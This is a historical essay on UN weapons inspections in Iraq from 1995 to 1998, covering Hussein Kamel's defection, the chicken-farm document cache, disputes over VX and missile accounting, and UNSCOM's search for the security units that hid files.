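Biological weapons were the exception. Iraq had owed information about them since 1991 but still claimed that it had only ever had ten people doing defensive research. UNSCOM had evidence, some of it from supplier governments, that Iraq had bought or tried to buy everything it needed to produce biological agents. At the end of May, Tariq Aziz said Iraq would address the biological question in late June if UNSCOM and the IAEA reported that the missile, chemical and nuclear files were closed, and if the prospects for lifting sanctions looked good.

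On 1 July 1995, Iraqi officials admitted in a short oral presentation that Iraq had produced biological agents for offensive use, but denied having put any into weapons. Later that month Saddam Hussein threatened to end cooperation unless the Security Council moved towards lifting sanctions, and his foreign minister set a deadline of 31 August. On 4 August Iraq gave Ekeus a written biological declaration that repeated the denial.

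If Kamel had not defected, the crisis over Iraq's missiles and chemical weapons might plausibly have ended at this point. Robin Wright of the Los Angeles Times, interviewed for Frontline's *A Defector's Revelations*, thought the whole crisis might have ended. But UNSCOM had told the Council plainly that Iraq had not met its biological obligations. The August declaration would probably not have changed UNSCOM's view, since its experts had seen a draft in July and strongly advised Iraq not to submit it.

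### The defection and the detour to the farm

Kamel left Baghdad on 7 August and reached Amman the next day. He had run Iraq's military industries, including the secret nuclear programme, so the government had to assume he could expose almost anything. On 13 August General Amer Rashid, the oil minister and a former head of the Military Industrialization Corporation, wrote to Ekeus to invite him back to Baghdad. Rashid said in the letter that Kamel had ordered technical staff to hide information from the inspectors and not to tell Aziz or Rashid about the order. The next day Aziz withdrew the deadline.

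Ekeus and the IAEA's Zifferero arrived on 17 August. That evening Iraq admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents just before the Gulf War, according to UNSCOM's report of 11 October, the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). Over the next two days Iraq admitted making its own engines for Scud-type missiles. It also told the IAEA about a crash programme to build a nuclear weapon.

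Iraq had already admitted the extent of its biological and nuclear programmes to Ekeus and Zifferero before they met Kamel on 22 August, although Frontline's introduction credits him with revealing it. Iraq evidently confessed because it feared what Kamel might say. Its admissions included the crash programme, which Kamel then denied.

On 20 August, as he prepared to leave, Ekeus complained publicly that Iraq had given him no documents that could help verify its new statements. It had given the IAEA some papers in separate talks. Shortly afterwards Rashid contacted him and suggested that on his way to the airfield he stop at a farm, where he would find items of great interest. Ekeus was sceptical, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Arms Sleuths Battle Iraqi Deceit* (1997), but he went with eight colleagues. In the chicken house they found metal and wooden boxes packed with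 papers, microfiches, computer diskettes, videotapes, photographs and some banned missile components. Shipping containers at the farm held other equipment. Ekeus had the boxes taken to the UN monitoring centre in Baghdad and flew on to Jordan.

### Kamel's interview in Amman

Ekeus and Zifferero questioned Kamel for about three hours on the evening of 22 August, through an interpreter from the Jordanian royal court. N. Smidovich of UNSCOM also took part and wrote the notes, which survive as UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995). When Smidovich asked whether Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons and agents, Kamel answered that "nothing remained". He said Iraq had destroyed them after the inspections began, and told his visitors not to underestimate how effective they were. He later added that he had personally ordered the destruction of all chemical weapons, and said, "All weapons - biological,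 chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed."

Kamel also said that Iraq had kept what it needed to start again. It had no missiles left, but it had blueprints and moulds for making them, and it had designs for enriching uranium on microfiche. He said the Special Republican Guard was hiding two missile launchers and computer disks with nuclear information in the same place, and that Saddam's son Qusay and a general called Kamal Mustafa knew where. Staff of the Military Industrialization Corporation had been told to take documents home, and Kamel said he thought there would be "a new war of searches".

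Kamel's evidence was uneven. He denied that there had been a crash nuclear programme. He did not remember Iraq resuming chemical weapons production after the war with Iran, although UNSCOM soon established that VX work had continued until December 1990. He could not recall a flight test of a chemical warhead, but Iraq admitted three such tests the following month. Some of these lapses may have been honest, since he was a manager who said he did not attend tests, but he also had reasons to play down programmes he had run.

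Hussein Kamel's claim that the weapons were gone is more credible than these denials, because he gained little from it. He told the inspectors that he intended to work against the regime, and an exile hoping for foreign support would have done better to say that Saddam still had an arsenal. But he brought no records of the destruction, and UNSCOM could not have closed its files on his word alone. In its October report, UNSCOM told the Council only that it had obtained "useful information" from the meeting, and did not pass on his claim that Iraq had destroyed everything.

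Kamel dismissed as a joke the idea that he had hidden the documents at his farm. He pointed out that Aziz claimed one day to be in charge of Iraq and the next that Kamel had been deceiving him.

### How many pages

Published figures for the size of the cache range from half a million pages to "millions", and they do not all cover the same material:

- UNSCOM's first estimate, after opening the boxes in Baghdad, was "well over half a million pages". This covered all the weapons programmes, though most of the papers were nuclear.
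- In early October the IAEA spoke of hundreds of thousands of pages about PC-3 and uranium enrichment, according to the United Nations (1995).
- In December the IAEA put the nuclear papers alone at "almost a million pages", in a letter printed as the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) of 18 December. That total included papers that Iraq had handed over during the August talks.
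- The Monitor's article, based partly on an interview with Ekeus, gave over a million pages for everything at the farm. UNSCOM later told the Security Council "millions", in the briefing published by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

Other accounts give 680,000 pages in 147 boxes, sometimes rounded to 150. UNSCOM's October report mentions only "numerous" boxes, but 680,000 pages would fit its first estimate.

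The larger totals probably include film. The cache contained some 50,000 aperture cards (cards with a piece of microfilm mounted in them), according to the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996). Iraq also went on handing over material, and by August 1996 it had supplied nine kilometres of microfilm, or about 480,000 frames going by the IAEA's figures. The farm therefore seems to have held between half a million and a million sheets of paper, and more than a million pages counting the film.

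### What the papers added to the confessions

The documents made the most difference on chemical weapons, about which Iraq had admitted least in August. In March 1995 Iraq had declared that it made VX only on a laboratory scale, between April 1987 and September 1988, and stopped because the product was poor and unstable. UNSCOM's chemical experts found papers at the farm that contradicted this and confronted Iraqi officials with them in September. UNSCOM concluded that the work had begun by May 1985, continued without a break until December 1990 and reached an industrial scale. In a 1989 document, an Iraqi author proposed keeping a strategic store of a compound one step short of VX, ready for use at any time.

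Iraq then raised its figure for VX production from 260 kilograms to 3.3 tonnes. But it also admitted making 65 tonnes of choline, an ingredient used only for VX. That was enough for about 90 tonnes of the agent, and Iraq had enough of two other ingredients for more than 400 tonnes. UNSCOM found no conclusive evidence of what had happened to these chemicals. The papers also showed that Iraq's main chemical weapons establishment, which claimed to have declared all its purchases, had left out at least $100 million of them.

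The documents therefore increased the amount of material that UNSCOM could not account for. In June UNSCOM had been confident about chemical weapons, but by October it could not rule out that Iraq still had stocks of VX.

The missile documents came from several projects, including those to modify Scuds and to make guidance systems and engines. Together with Iraq's admissions, they undermined an account that UNSCOM had thought essentially complete. Iraq had said in 1992 that it had secretly destroyed 89 missiles, but UNSCOM now put the number at 83, and later settled on 85. UNSCOM believed that Iraq had inflated the figure to hide its use of missiles in undeclared tests and in attempts to build its own. Late in September, Iraqi officials also disclosed designs for missiles with a range of up to 3,000 kilometres and for a special missile to carry a nuclear device.

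Iraq had already described its crash nuclear weapons programme before the visit to the farm. The programme began in August or September 1990, around the time of the invasion of Kuwait. Iraq's own enrichment plants were not ready, so it planned to divert highly enriched uranium from its research reactor fuel, which the IAEA inspected regularly. The invasion had led Iraq to speed up work on the bomb, but until shortly before they disclosed the programme, Iraqi officials had explained gaps in their records by saying that the invasion brought nearly all the atomic energy commission's work to a halt.

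The papers and the discussions that followed helped the IAEA see how far this plan could have got. In 1988 Iraq planned to have its first weapon in 1991, but the design was far too heavy for a missile, so the designers were told to reduce the payload to about a tonne. A rocket able to carry that weight nearly 1,200 kilometres would not have been ready until 1993. The IAEA thought the crash programme probably relied on a modified Scud-type missile with a range of 650 kilometres, but its Iraqi counterparts dismissed that option as impractical.

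By August 1996 the IAEA had what appeared to be an almost complete set of PC-3's 1,572 technical reports, some from the farm and some from later handovers. It also had many drawings of gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines Iraq had been developing to enrich uranium. Experts used the centrifuge papers to work out how much foreign help Iraq had received, which the documents captured in 1991 had largely not shown.

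The farm documents added least about biological weapons. Iraq now declared that it had made at least 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,500 litres of anthrax. It said it had deployed bombs and warheads filled with biological agents at four locations in January 1991. In May, it had assured UNSCOM in writing that it acquired munitions of these types only for chemical weapons. UNSCOM stressed that the new account rested entirely on Iraq's own statements. The biological documents from the farm appeared to be a fraction of what the programme had produced, and some of the studies in them differed from those Iraqi scientists described.

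### What was missing

UNSCOM told the Security Council in its later briefing that three kinds of document were missing from the cache:

- integration drawings for the Scud missile, which Iraq would need above all other drawings to resume production;
- "cookbooks" with detailed recipes for making chemical agents and their ingredients;
- any meaningful papers on putting biological agents into weapons.

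Barton Gellman, who covered UNSCOM for The Washington Post, told Frontline that all the biological papers described research. He concluded that Iraq had withheld something important in each field, "usually the most important thing". UNSCOM also noted that the boxes held nothing from the headquarters of the Military Industrialization Corporation or from the Ministry of Defence, whose archives senior Iraqi officials had recently described as intact.

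Some of these gaps result from the way the cache was assembled. Iraq had always claimed that it ordered the destruction of all its weapons documents in 1991. After the discovery, it admitted that a "high authority" had instead ordered the directors of weapons sites to protect their important papers, which they understood to mean papers on production technology. The directors hurriedly packed a selection, and men from the security organisations collected it without written orders or receipts.

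The papers had therefore survived because they would be useful for making weapons again. They were good evidence of what Iraq had known how to do, but a poor source for counting what it had made and destroyed, because site directors following this order had no reason to pack a ministry's archive or a record of blown-up warheads.

A director packing documents to preserve production technology would have included the recipes and Scud drawings, so the order does not explain why they were missing. Their absence supports UNSCOM's suspicion that someone went through the boxes before handing them over. It does not show that Iraq still had the papers, because someone could have burned them.

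UNSCOM still called the find one of the most significant breakthroughs of its four years in Iraq. It wrote in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), dated 17 December, that the papers had considerably sped up its work rather than delaying it.

### Iraq's story that Kamel acted alone

Iraq gave several accounts of how the documents were found. Ekeus told the Monitor that officials first credited a girlfriend of Kamel's, then withdrew this and said an army officer had seen the farm in a dream. "We gave up at that stage," he said. In a later version, security staff of the Military Industrialization Corporation had found the documents on 9 August while investigating the farm. UNSCOM noted that to accept this version, it had to believe the staff forgot to report the documents until late on 18 August.

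The farm manager gave a different account, saying that the Special Security Organization had taken him into custody on 9 August, seized the farm and brought material there. Iraq denied that the organization had been involved. When UNSCOM asked for the results of the official investigation, Iraq replied that there had not been one, although its own account depended on one.

UNSCOM compared these accounts with three aerial or satellite images, which it showed to the Council:

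- On 26 July, before Kamel left, about ten containers stood between two sheds. Iraq said that they were for the potato harvest, but UNSCOM found no such containers in pictures from other years.
- On 9 August, the day after Kamel reached Jordan, the containers had gone. Trucks were coming and going, and boxes and crates were stacked near the place where Ekeus later found the documents.
- On 19 August, the day before Ekeus's visit, there were no trucks or containers.

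The pictures show people moving boxes at the farm just after Kamel fled, so he could not have been supervising in person. The timing is consistent with the manager's date. The pictures do not identify the people or show what was in the containers, and Kamel's own associates might have been clearing up after him. The last picture is also hard to reconcile with UNSCOM's October report, which mentions shipping containers at the farm on 20 August. Either the containers arrived overnight or they were not visible in the picture.

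UNSCOM suggested that the Special Security Organization had gathered documents from several hiding places around Baghdad, including officials' homes, and spent nine days sorting them into papers to surrender and papers to keep. High-ranking defectors had told UNSCOM about the hiding places. UNSCOM acknowledged to the Security Council that it did not have "strong evidence to state with absolute assurance" that the organization had done this, but it called its information credible and said Iraq ought to answer the questions it raised.

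In March 1998 an inspection team obtained further evidence, a paper from the Al-Farouk factory, which had made launchers for Iraq's extended-range Scuds. Iraq had said that the factory and the other sites in the missile programme gave all their documents to Kamel's representatives for destruction by October 1991. The paper, dated 1993, referred to a meeting on 20 February that year. The factory undertook to make sure that no official documents of interest to UNSCOM remained on its premises or at any establishment it dealt with. It would move documents to "alternative sites" and destroy "soiled" ones, but exempt its commercial section's papers.

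This contradicts Iraq's claim that the factory had nothing left to hide after October 1991, and shows that ordinary factory managers helped hide documents. It is weaker evidence against the claim that Kamel was in charge, because the factory belonged to the military industries he ran. Iraq had separately admitted that an effort to hide, copy and destroy documents continued until February 1993, so the date of the meeting contradicted only some of its statements.

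The better arguments against Iraq's story came from the cache and from Iraq's own admissions. The papers included an order from a high-level committee to disguise the Al Atheer plant. By Iraq's account, the men who collected the boxes in 1991 belonged to the security organisations responsible for protecting the president.

### How the boxes reached the farm

The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched Iraq for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion, reconstructed the documents' route in *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004). It concluded that Kamel and Qusay Hussein were both behind the effort to hide them. In April and May 1991, on Kamel's orders, weapons establishments gave their technical papers to security officers, who passed truckloads of them to the Special Security Organization and the Special Republican Guard. Other security staff hid PC-3's papers separately, and for a time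 some of these travelled back and forth between Baghdad and western Iraq in a railway wagon.

The documents were in the Baghdad house of a Special Republican Guard officer until 1993, when another officer, Colonel Walid Tawfiq al-Nasiri, moved them to a safe house near the Republican Palace. When Kamel fled, Qusay summoned Walid and asked about them. Soon afterwards Kamal Mustafa, Walid's former commander, told him to take them out of the city. Walid took them in seven to nine trucks to a farm west of Baghdad. Some days later, Mustafa ordered him to burn them.

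After nearly two days, Walid's men had burned about a quarter of the documents. Then the head of a directorate in the Special Security Organization told him to stop and move the rest. Apparently someone had thought of using them to incriminate Kamel. A convoy took the boxes by night to Kamel's chicken farm, where men in civilian clothes directed the unloading. A second convoy brought aluminium and special steel bought for centrifuges. Inspectors later noticed pebbles in the dust on top of the boxes, as if someone had thrown dirt over them to make them look long undisturbed. The president's secretary arranged for Ekeus to hear about the farm.

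The Iraq Survey Group relied heavily on interviews with detainees, and it warned that many of them shifted blame to people who were dead or out of reach. Kamel and Qusay were both dead by then. Kamel had returned to Iraq in February 1996, reportedly after being promised a pardon, and members of his own clan killed him within days. But the account has some independent support. In Amman, Kamel had named Qusay and Kamal Mustafa as the people who knew where the nuclear computer disks were, and UNSCOM had deduced in the 1990s that security units brought the documents to the farm after Kamel defected.

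The two versions differ on timing. The storage and burning took days, so Walid's convoy must have reached the chicken farm well after 9 August and cannot have delivered the crates in that day's picture. There may have been more than one delivery. The Survey Group's account also does not explain the ten containers seen in July.

Another possible explanation for the missing recipes and drawings is that some or all of them were in the quarter of the papers that Walid's men burned. If so, UNSCOM spent the following years asking Iraq for papers that no longer existed. Iraq could have cleared this up only by admitting that it had burned documents in August 1995 and planted the rest. The planted papers survived because officials changed their plan late so that they could blame someone else.

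### What the regime learned

After Kamel fled, Iraq tightened control over its staff. A former nuclear scientist told the Survey Group that about 500 nuclear scientists and officials signed statements promising not to hide equipment or documents. In 1996 the leadership reportedly required weapons scientists to hand in any such documents they had at home or face possible execution. The minister for military industry gave a similar order in 1997, and his scientists handed in rooms full of papers, which supports Kamel's remark that staff had taken documents home. The papers went to the Iraqi office that dealt with the inspectors, and the minister did not know what became of them.

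Iraq also began to give UNSCOM the kinds of supporting documents it had previously said were destroyed, including contracts, orders and minutes of meetings with missile suppliers. In November 1995 it handed over a junior engineer's personal diary about the destruction of chemical and biological bombs. Each disclosure helped with verification but also showed that Iraq's earlier statements about its records had been false.

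The Survey Group reported that Iraq regarded its disclosures as a gesture of goodwill and expected them to improve relations. Relations improved only briefly. UNSCOM concluded that officials at the highest levels of the state had deceived it for years, and it redirected its inspections towards documents and the people around the president. According to Aziz, the defection also persuaded Saddam to accept the UN's oil-for-food programme, which let Iraq sell some oil under supervision while sanctions stayed in place. The Survey Group found that Iraq's leaders came to associate cooperation with closer scrutiny, longer sanctions and the threat of war, and began looking for ways to weaken the sanctions instead of satisfying the inspectors.

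Iraq was partly responsible for this. It had handed over an incomplete archive and given a false story about it, and much of UNSCOM's new suspicion was about the story. But a complete and honest handover would also have hurt Iraq at first, because the VX papers would have revealed the same tonnes of unaccounted-for ingredients.

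## The search for the organisation that moved the files, 1996 to 1998

From March 1996 UNSCOM looked for the people and units that moved Iraq's hidden weapons and documents, as well as for the weapons and documents themselves. The search led inspectors to the bases of the security services that guarded Saddam Hussein. Iraq delayed or refused many of these inspections, and more than once inspectors saw vehicles leaving or papers burning while they waited outside. UNSCOM gathered good evidence that security units had hidden weapons material and files until 1995. Its evidence that they were still doing so was weaker, and it never found the missiles it thought they were hiding.

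### Why UNSCOM changed its method

UNSCOM reasoned that storing, guarding and moving the chicken-farm papers for four years had taken trucks, safe buildings, communications and trusted men, and it called this arrangement the concealment mechanism. According to UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1997), the investigation aimed to establish whether everything Iraq had kept back in 1991 had since come to light, and whether the mechanism was still working. The second question also mattered for future monitoring, because by 1996 UNSCOM had cameras and resident inspectors at more than 250 sites, and they would be of limited use if Iraq still had an organisation for keeping things away from them.

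Ekeus began this search some time after the farm papers turned up. According to a Washington Institute report from early 1997, Iraq was open with UNSCOM in the autumn of 1995 but went back to deception in January and February 1996. Late in 1995 UNSCOM had also caught Iraq importing gyroscopes for long-range missiles. Kamel was in Jordan by then, so he could hardly be responsible for all the hiding.

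The new method was attractive because inspectors could learn to recognise a security unit's base, commanders and vehicles, whereas a box of papers could be anywhere. In *Iraq* (1998), an article for The Independent, Robert Fisk reported that Nikita Smidovich, the Russian who first led these inspections, kept meeting the same Iraqi commanders at different sites. While he waited at the front gates, American U-2 surveillance planes working for UNSCOM photographed trucks leaving by the back. Fisk also wrote that the pictures showed the same number plates at several sites. That detail is doubtful, since a photograph taken from high altitude mostly shows the roof of a truck, but inspectors on the ground could have noted the plates.

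### Who UNSCOM thought was moving the files

UNSCOM described the mechanism most fully in its last major report, which Türk and van Walsum circulated in January 1999. According to the report, a small committee of senior officials under Abed Hamid Mahmoud, the presidential secretary, directed a unit that moved, hid and guarded the material. The Special Security Organization helped run this unit and watched the inspectors. UNSCOM had also linked the Special Republican Guard to transport and storage, and the intelligence service, the Mukhabarat, to secret purchases abroad.

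The strongest evidence concerned the men who moved the material. Pictures from 1991 showed Special Republican Guard vehicles moving nuclear equipment that Iraq was hiding from the IAEA, and UNSCOM had Major Izzadin's account of the missile parts at his villa. In 1996 Iraq admitted that officers of the Guard had looked after the chicken-farm papers from September 1991 to August 1995, but said there were only two, both from Kamel's bodyguard. In September 1997, after 15 months of denials, it acknowledged that parts of the Guard had kept banned material safe and that the Mukhabarat had taken part in secret purchases.

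UNSCOM based its theory that the Special Security Organization had moved the files partly on the farm manager's account of the days before the handover. It also had U-2 pictures from June 1996, which showed vehicles moving at the organisation's and the Guard's sites next to presidential areas while Iraq was delaying inspectors elsewhere. The pictures fit the theory but don't prove it, because an agency that protects a president might well move him or his papers when foreign inspectors gather nearby.

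UNSCOM cited only recent information from several unnamed sources for the presidential secretary's role. It wrote that the sources differed on minor details and agreed on the main points, but their agreement supports the claim only if they did not all get the story from the same place. UNSCOM produced no order from the committee and no minutes of its meetings. Most of what it could document happened before August 1995, but it believed the committee was still at work in 1998.

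### The stand-offs of March and June 1996

The team for UNSCOM 143, the first inspection aimed at the concealment mechanism, had more than 50 members and 16 vehicles. It told Iraq that it was looking for missiles, missile parts, launchers and large boxes of documents. Iraq delayed the team at four sites between 8 and 15 March: the Ministry of Irrigation, a Republican Guard training institute, a headquarters of the Special Republican Guard and another Republican Guard site. A White House timeline lists five sites, with delays of up to 17 hours. The team eventually entered all the sites but found nothing it was looking for.

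Tariq Aziz defended the delays in a letter circulated by Iraq's ambassador, Hamdoon (*Letter dated 17 March 1996 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq*, 1996). Aziz wrote that the team had asked to enter the ministry at nine on a Friday evening, when the people with the keys had gone home. He said that 104 teams had visited Iraq since the Ministry of Agriculture affair in 1992 without asking to see a place of this kind, and that this same team had visited nine other sites without trouble.

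Aziz also argued that Iraq could not have removed anything during the delays. The inspectors had arrived without notice and surrounded each site, and their helicopters had photographed it before, during and after the search, with only two breaks of 20 to 30 minutes for refuelling. This argument is strong for missiles, because a crew would struggle to get an object more than ten metres long past 50 inspectors and a helicopter. UNSCOM had reason to conclude there had been no missiles at these four sites when it arrived. It is weaker for documents. Although Aziz wrote that inspectors could very easily check whether anyone had burned papers, they could hardly tell whether someone had walked out with a folder.

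In May 1996 another team went to Baghdad to ask how the chicken-farm papers had been moved. According to UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1996), Iraqi officials replied that the boxes at the farm were only part of the hidden collection, and that the rest had been burned at another farm west of Baghdad a few days before the handover. The Iraq Survey Group later came to much the same conclusion, so the burning probably explains some of the missing documents.

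But the officials had combined this with the story that Kamel's girlfriend had told them about the farm. In August Iraq admitted that it had ordered its representative to give false information so that UNSCOM would not investigate the security services. After that, UNSCOM had little reason to believe that the papers had been burned, and it kept asking for them. Iraq also broke off the May talks when the team turned to the role of the security services.

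UNSCOM therefore tried to inspect the services directly. In June a team called UNSCOM 150 named six sites, most belonging to the Special Republican Guard and the Republican Guard, and Iraq refused it entry to four. On 12 June the Security Council unanimously demanded access in Resolution 1060. Iraq turned the team away again the next day.

### The access rules of 22 June 1996

The Council sent Ekeus to Baghdad to get access. Aziz told him that the sites involved Iraq's sovereignty and national security. On 22 June the two signed a joint statement in which Iraq promised immediate and unconditional access to every site, and UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's legitimate security concerns. Ekeus also issued rules, or "modalities", for inspecting sensitive sites. According to an undated US Department of Defense paper, *Why did UNSCOM Executive Director Ekeus agree to the sensitive site modalities*,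 Ekeus thought he had no other way to make Iraq comply.

UNSCOM's later protests show that the rules let Iraq declare a site sensitive when a team arrived. Iraq then had to freeze all movement inside while the team waited for a senior Iraqi representative. Four inspectors could then go in. Ekeus expected the rules to apply to very few places, but Iraq applied the label to sites belonging to the Special Republican Guard, the Republican Guard, the Special Security Organization, the Mukhabarat and the General Security Service. These bodies included the organisations UNSCOM was investigating.

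The freeze gave the inspectors the clear protection for documents that they had lacked in 1991. It banned all movement at a site, whereas Resolution 707 may not have covered documents. In return, UNSCOM accepted a wait. Ekeus told the Iraq Inquiry that the rules guaranteed inspections but "implied some delay of access". The value of this bargain depended on Iraq keeping to the freeze, which the inspectors could not enforce from outside the fence.

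Iraq soon broke the rules. On 16 and 18 July it stopped another team on the road to a site, saying that the route crossed "presidential areas". After the team had given up, Aziz offered to accompany some inspectors to the site. They went on 21 July and found a transport and communications base of the Special Republican Guard. Iraqi officials conceded that vehicle movements nearby might have looked suspicious, but said the trucks had been carrying concrete pillars about the size and shape of Scud missiles.

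Inspectors returned to the base in August. Iraq delayed them again, refused to let their helicopter fly over, and allowed at least two vehicles to leave before the inspectors got in. It also refused to show them the pillars, though a short visit could have settled much of the matter if the pillars existed. General Amer Rashid declared that Iraq would allow no more inspections or interviews about suspicious vehicles.

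The delays grew more damaging as the searches shifted from missiles to documents. According to the Washington Institute's summary, Scott Ritter, a former American marine who succeeded Smidovich as head of the concealment teams, said after resigning in 1998 that Iraq changed its hiding arrangements every 30 days. UNSCOM's information could therefore go out of date before inspectors reached a site, and if a further wait at the gate made the search futile, Iraq could point out that they had found nothing.

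### Burning papers and a captured document, September 1997

By mid-1997 refusals were common again. In June Iraq kept inspectors out of three sites and produced only one of the 18 people they asked to interview. Richard Butler, who took over from Ekeus on 1 July, reported better relations over the summer. In September a team investigating chemical and biological weapons went to several sites that Iraq declared sensitive.

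On 13 September an Iraqi officer aboard an UNSCOM helicopter manhandled an inspector who was photographing vehicles moving inside one of these sites. Four inspectors later entered the site and found signs that documents had been moved or removed. Two days later Iraq again failed to freeze movement at a site. According to the Acronym Institute, Butler told reporters on 16 September that "the freezing process did not occur" on two occasions. He also protested to Aziz, who replied on 17 September that these had been small, unintended incidents and that he had ordered his officials to follow the rules.

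That same day the team waited 50 minutes outside a site in central Baghdad for a senior Iraqi representative. The inspectors watched and videotaped through the fence as people moved files, burned documents and tipped cans of ash into a nearby river. The team still made a perfunctory search, but UNSCOM considered it worthless.

The videotape proved that Iraqi staff had used the wait to destroy papers, but UNSCOM acknowledged that it could not know what the papers were. They might have been weapons records, or lists of agents and radio codes that no security service would want foreigners to see. Under the 1996 rules, Iraq had agreed that nothing would move, so burning the papers was a violation whatever they contained. Without that agreement, UNSCOM would have had to show that the papers were relevant to weapons.

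Another team that month obtained a Special Security Organization document on biological activities and materials that could have civilian or military uses. UNSCOM now had reason to ask why an agency that protected the regime was dealing with biology. The reason may have been innocent, since bodyguards might test a president's food for toxins. When UNSCOM tried to follow up at one of the organisation's sites in a presidential area, Iraq refused to let it in.

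Between April and October 1997, UNSCOM's visiting teams inspected more than 170 sites and its resident teams made over 700 inspections, most of them without hindrance. Hindrance was disproportionately common at the sites where UNSCOM hoped to find the concealment mechanism. At the end of September and on 1 October, Iraq blocked three more inspections, saying the sites were presidential or residential. Butler replied that no such category of exempt sites existed. According to UNSCOM's chronology, he asked Aziz later in October to review the 1996 rules so that inspections would be credible.

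### From paper to disks

American officials and UN diplomats told Robin Wright of the Los Angeles Times that by late 1997 Iraqi scientists and officials were copying weapons data from paper onto small disks and dispersing the disks (*Iraq Hiding Arms Data on Computers Made in America*, 1997). UNSCOM added computer specialists to its teams. The specialists searched hard drives for material that Iraqi staff had copied to disks and then erased.

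Wright's anonymous sources did not describe any particular file that the specialists had recovered. They also said, without giving details, that Iraq was using computers for new work, including nuclear warhead designs. But the basic claim is credible, because Kamel had told UNSCOM in 1995 about hidden disks of nuclear information, and UNSCOM later reported that it regularly found files missing, rooms cleaned out and "purged computers" at the sites it inspected.

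The change made documents easier for Iraq to hide. Inspectors could use vehicles and helicopters to stop a truckload of boxes, but not a disk in somebody's pocket. Iraq could also hide several copies in different places, so inspectors who found one would not know how many others there were. But erasing a file, unlike burning a page, often leaves its contents on the drive until the computer writes over them. An official who did not know this could leave evidence behind while believing it was gone. Wright reported that inspectors called this the "Oliver North problem". North, a White House aide, shredded papers in the Iran-Contra scandal of the 1980s, but investigators recovered the information from a computer system.

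Inspectors were also away for about three weeks that November. On 29 October Iraq had announced that it would stop dealing with UNSCOM's American staff and given them seven days to leave. Wright's sources suspected that Iraq used the gap to scatter more data, which was reasonable, but no inspectors were there to see whether it did.

### The Air Force paper, July 1998

On 18 July 1998 inspectors searching the headquarters of the Iraqi Air Force found a document listing the "special" munitions that Iraq had used in its war with Iran. Iraq had long denied having papers on the subject. An Iraqi official took the document from the chief inspector almost at once, but members of the team had read part of it and recorded some figures. According to those figures, Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs than it had declared.

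This upset the material balance for chemical weapons. If Iraq had dropped 6,000 fewer bombs, it should have had 6,000 more left over in 1991, unless it had also overstated how many it started with. UNSCOM wrote in its last report that the discrepancy "invalidates the starting point" of its accounting. Ritter went further and said that several thousand bombs and 700 tons of chemical agent might well still be in Iraq.

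The figures alone were not enough to support Ritter's conclusion. The document might have covered only some air force units, or the officials who wrote Iraq's declaration might have guessed at wartime use. UNSCOM needed the full document to check, but Iraq had taken it back. UNSCOM's notes still recorded the damaging total but little of the detail that might have explained it, so taking the document back made it look worse.

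Iraq first promised to go through the document with Butler on his next visit. According to UNSCOM's *Report of the Executive Chairman on the activities of the Special Commission* (1998), Aziz told him in early August that Iraq would never hand it over. Aziz demanded that Butler report at once that Iraq had no banned weapons left. Butler said he did not have the evidence to say that, and Aziz ended the talks. On 5 August Iraq suspended cooperation with UNSCOM, except for some monitoring.

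### Iraq's case against the searches

Iraq argued that UNSCOM had created the crises it complained about. In their June 1998 presentation to Council members, Al-Sahaf and colleagues said that Iraq had opened up after Kamel's defection, but UNSCOM had responded by setting up a "Concealment Section". They accused UNSCOM of "poisoning" relations in every field of the inspections. They said each demand to enter a security site had led to a confrontation, then a Council resolution against Iraq, and finally American threats of force.

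They also pointed out that the section's theories had not led inspectors to any weapons. They said it had written a paper claiming that Iraq was hiding up to 25 missiles, one or two launchers, perhaps an imported nuclear bomb, and two nuclear devices without their cores. IAEA teams had reluctantly acted on its information and searched farms, a church and a monastery near Baghdad, but had found nothing. Inspectors had also searched the presidential sites with ground-penetrating radar and taken samples of soil, air and water.

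Those last searches followed a February 1998 agreement between Iraq and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, under which senior diplomats accompanied the inspectors. UNSCOM had wanted to look for documents and computer data at the sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Strikes New Deal On Inspections at Special Sites* (1998). But Iraq had kept inspectors out of such sites since the previous autumn, which gave it months to remove any files, so the searches were a poor test of whether it had kept documents there.

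The empty searches should still have counted for more than UNSCOM allowed. If the hiding places changed every month and any delay ruined a search, almost no empty building could count against the theory. UNSCOM sometimes treated obstruction itself as evidence. In October 1997 it told the Council that with full access it would very likely find banned items, and that Iraq's efforts to block the investigation "tend to affirm this view". But Iraq could have made the searches more informative by observing the freeze. It could also have shown UNSCOM how the hiding had ended, but it refused to discuss this when Butler asked for evidence.

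Iraq's security objection had more substance. To find the mechanism, UNSCOM wanted to know which officers, vehicles and bases belonged to the units around Saddam Hussein, and anyone planning to kill or overthrow him would have wanted much the same information. In an October 1997 letter held in the UN archives, Iraq complained that the U-2 was spying on "Iraq and its leadership". Fisk reported that Iraqi officials expected the findings to reach Israel, and that UN sources privately admitted they could not guarantee they wouldn't.

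UNSCOM accepted that its work had brought it to "the intersection of legitimate security functions" and its own duty to find banned weapons. Iraq was largely responsible for this overlap, because it had given the hidden files to the president's guards. The danger to the president was still real, and it gave his guards a reason to burn papers unrelated to weapons.

### What the intelligence agencies were doing

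Iraq had accused the United States of using UNSCOM to gather military intelligence well before the 1997 crisis. When Iraq's foreign minister repeated the charge in September 1996, Ekeus dismissed it as baseless. UNSCOM openly relied on intelligence from governments because it had no spies of its own, and the dispute was over what those governments were getting in return. Ritter said UNSCOM took information from any UN member willing to provide it, including Israel.

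In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence services had placed agents and eavesdropping equipment in UN inspection teams for three years to listen to the Iraqi military, without UNSCOM's knowledge. The newspaper cited US government employees and classified documents, in a passage that the Institute for Public Accuracy reproduces. Butler had said in January, "Have we facilitated spying? Are we spies? Absolutely not." He may have been sincere, but if the Post's account is correct, UNSCOM had facilitated spying.

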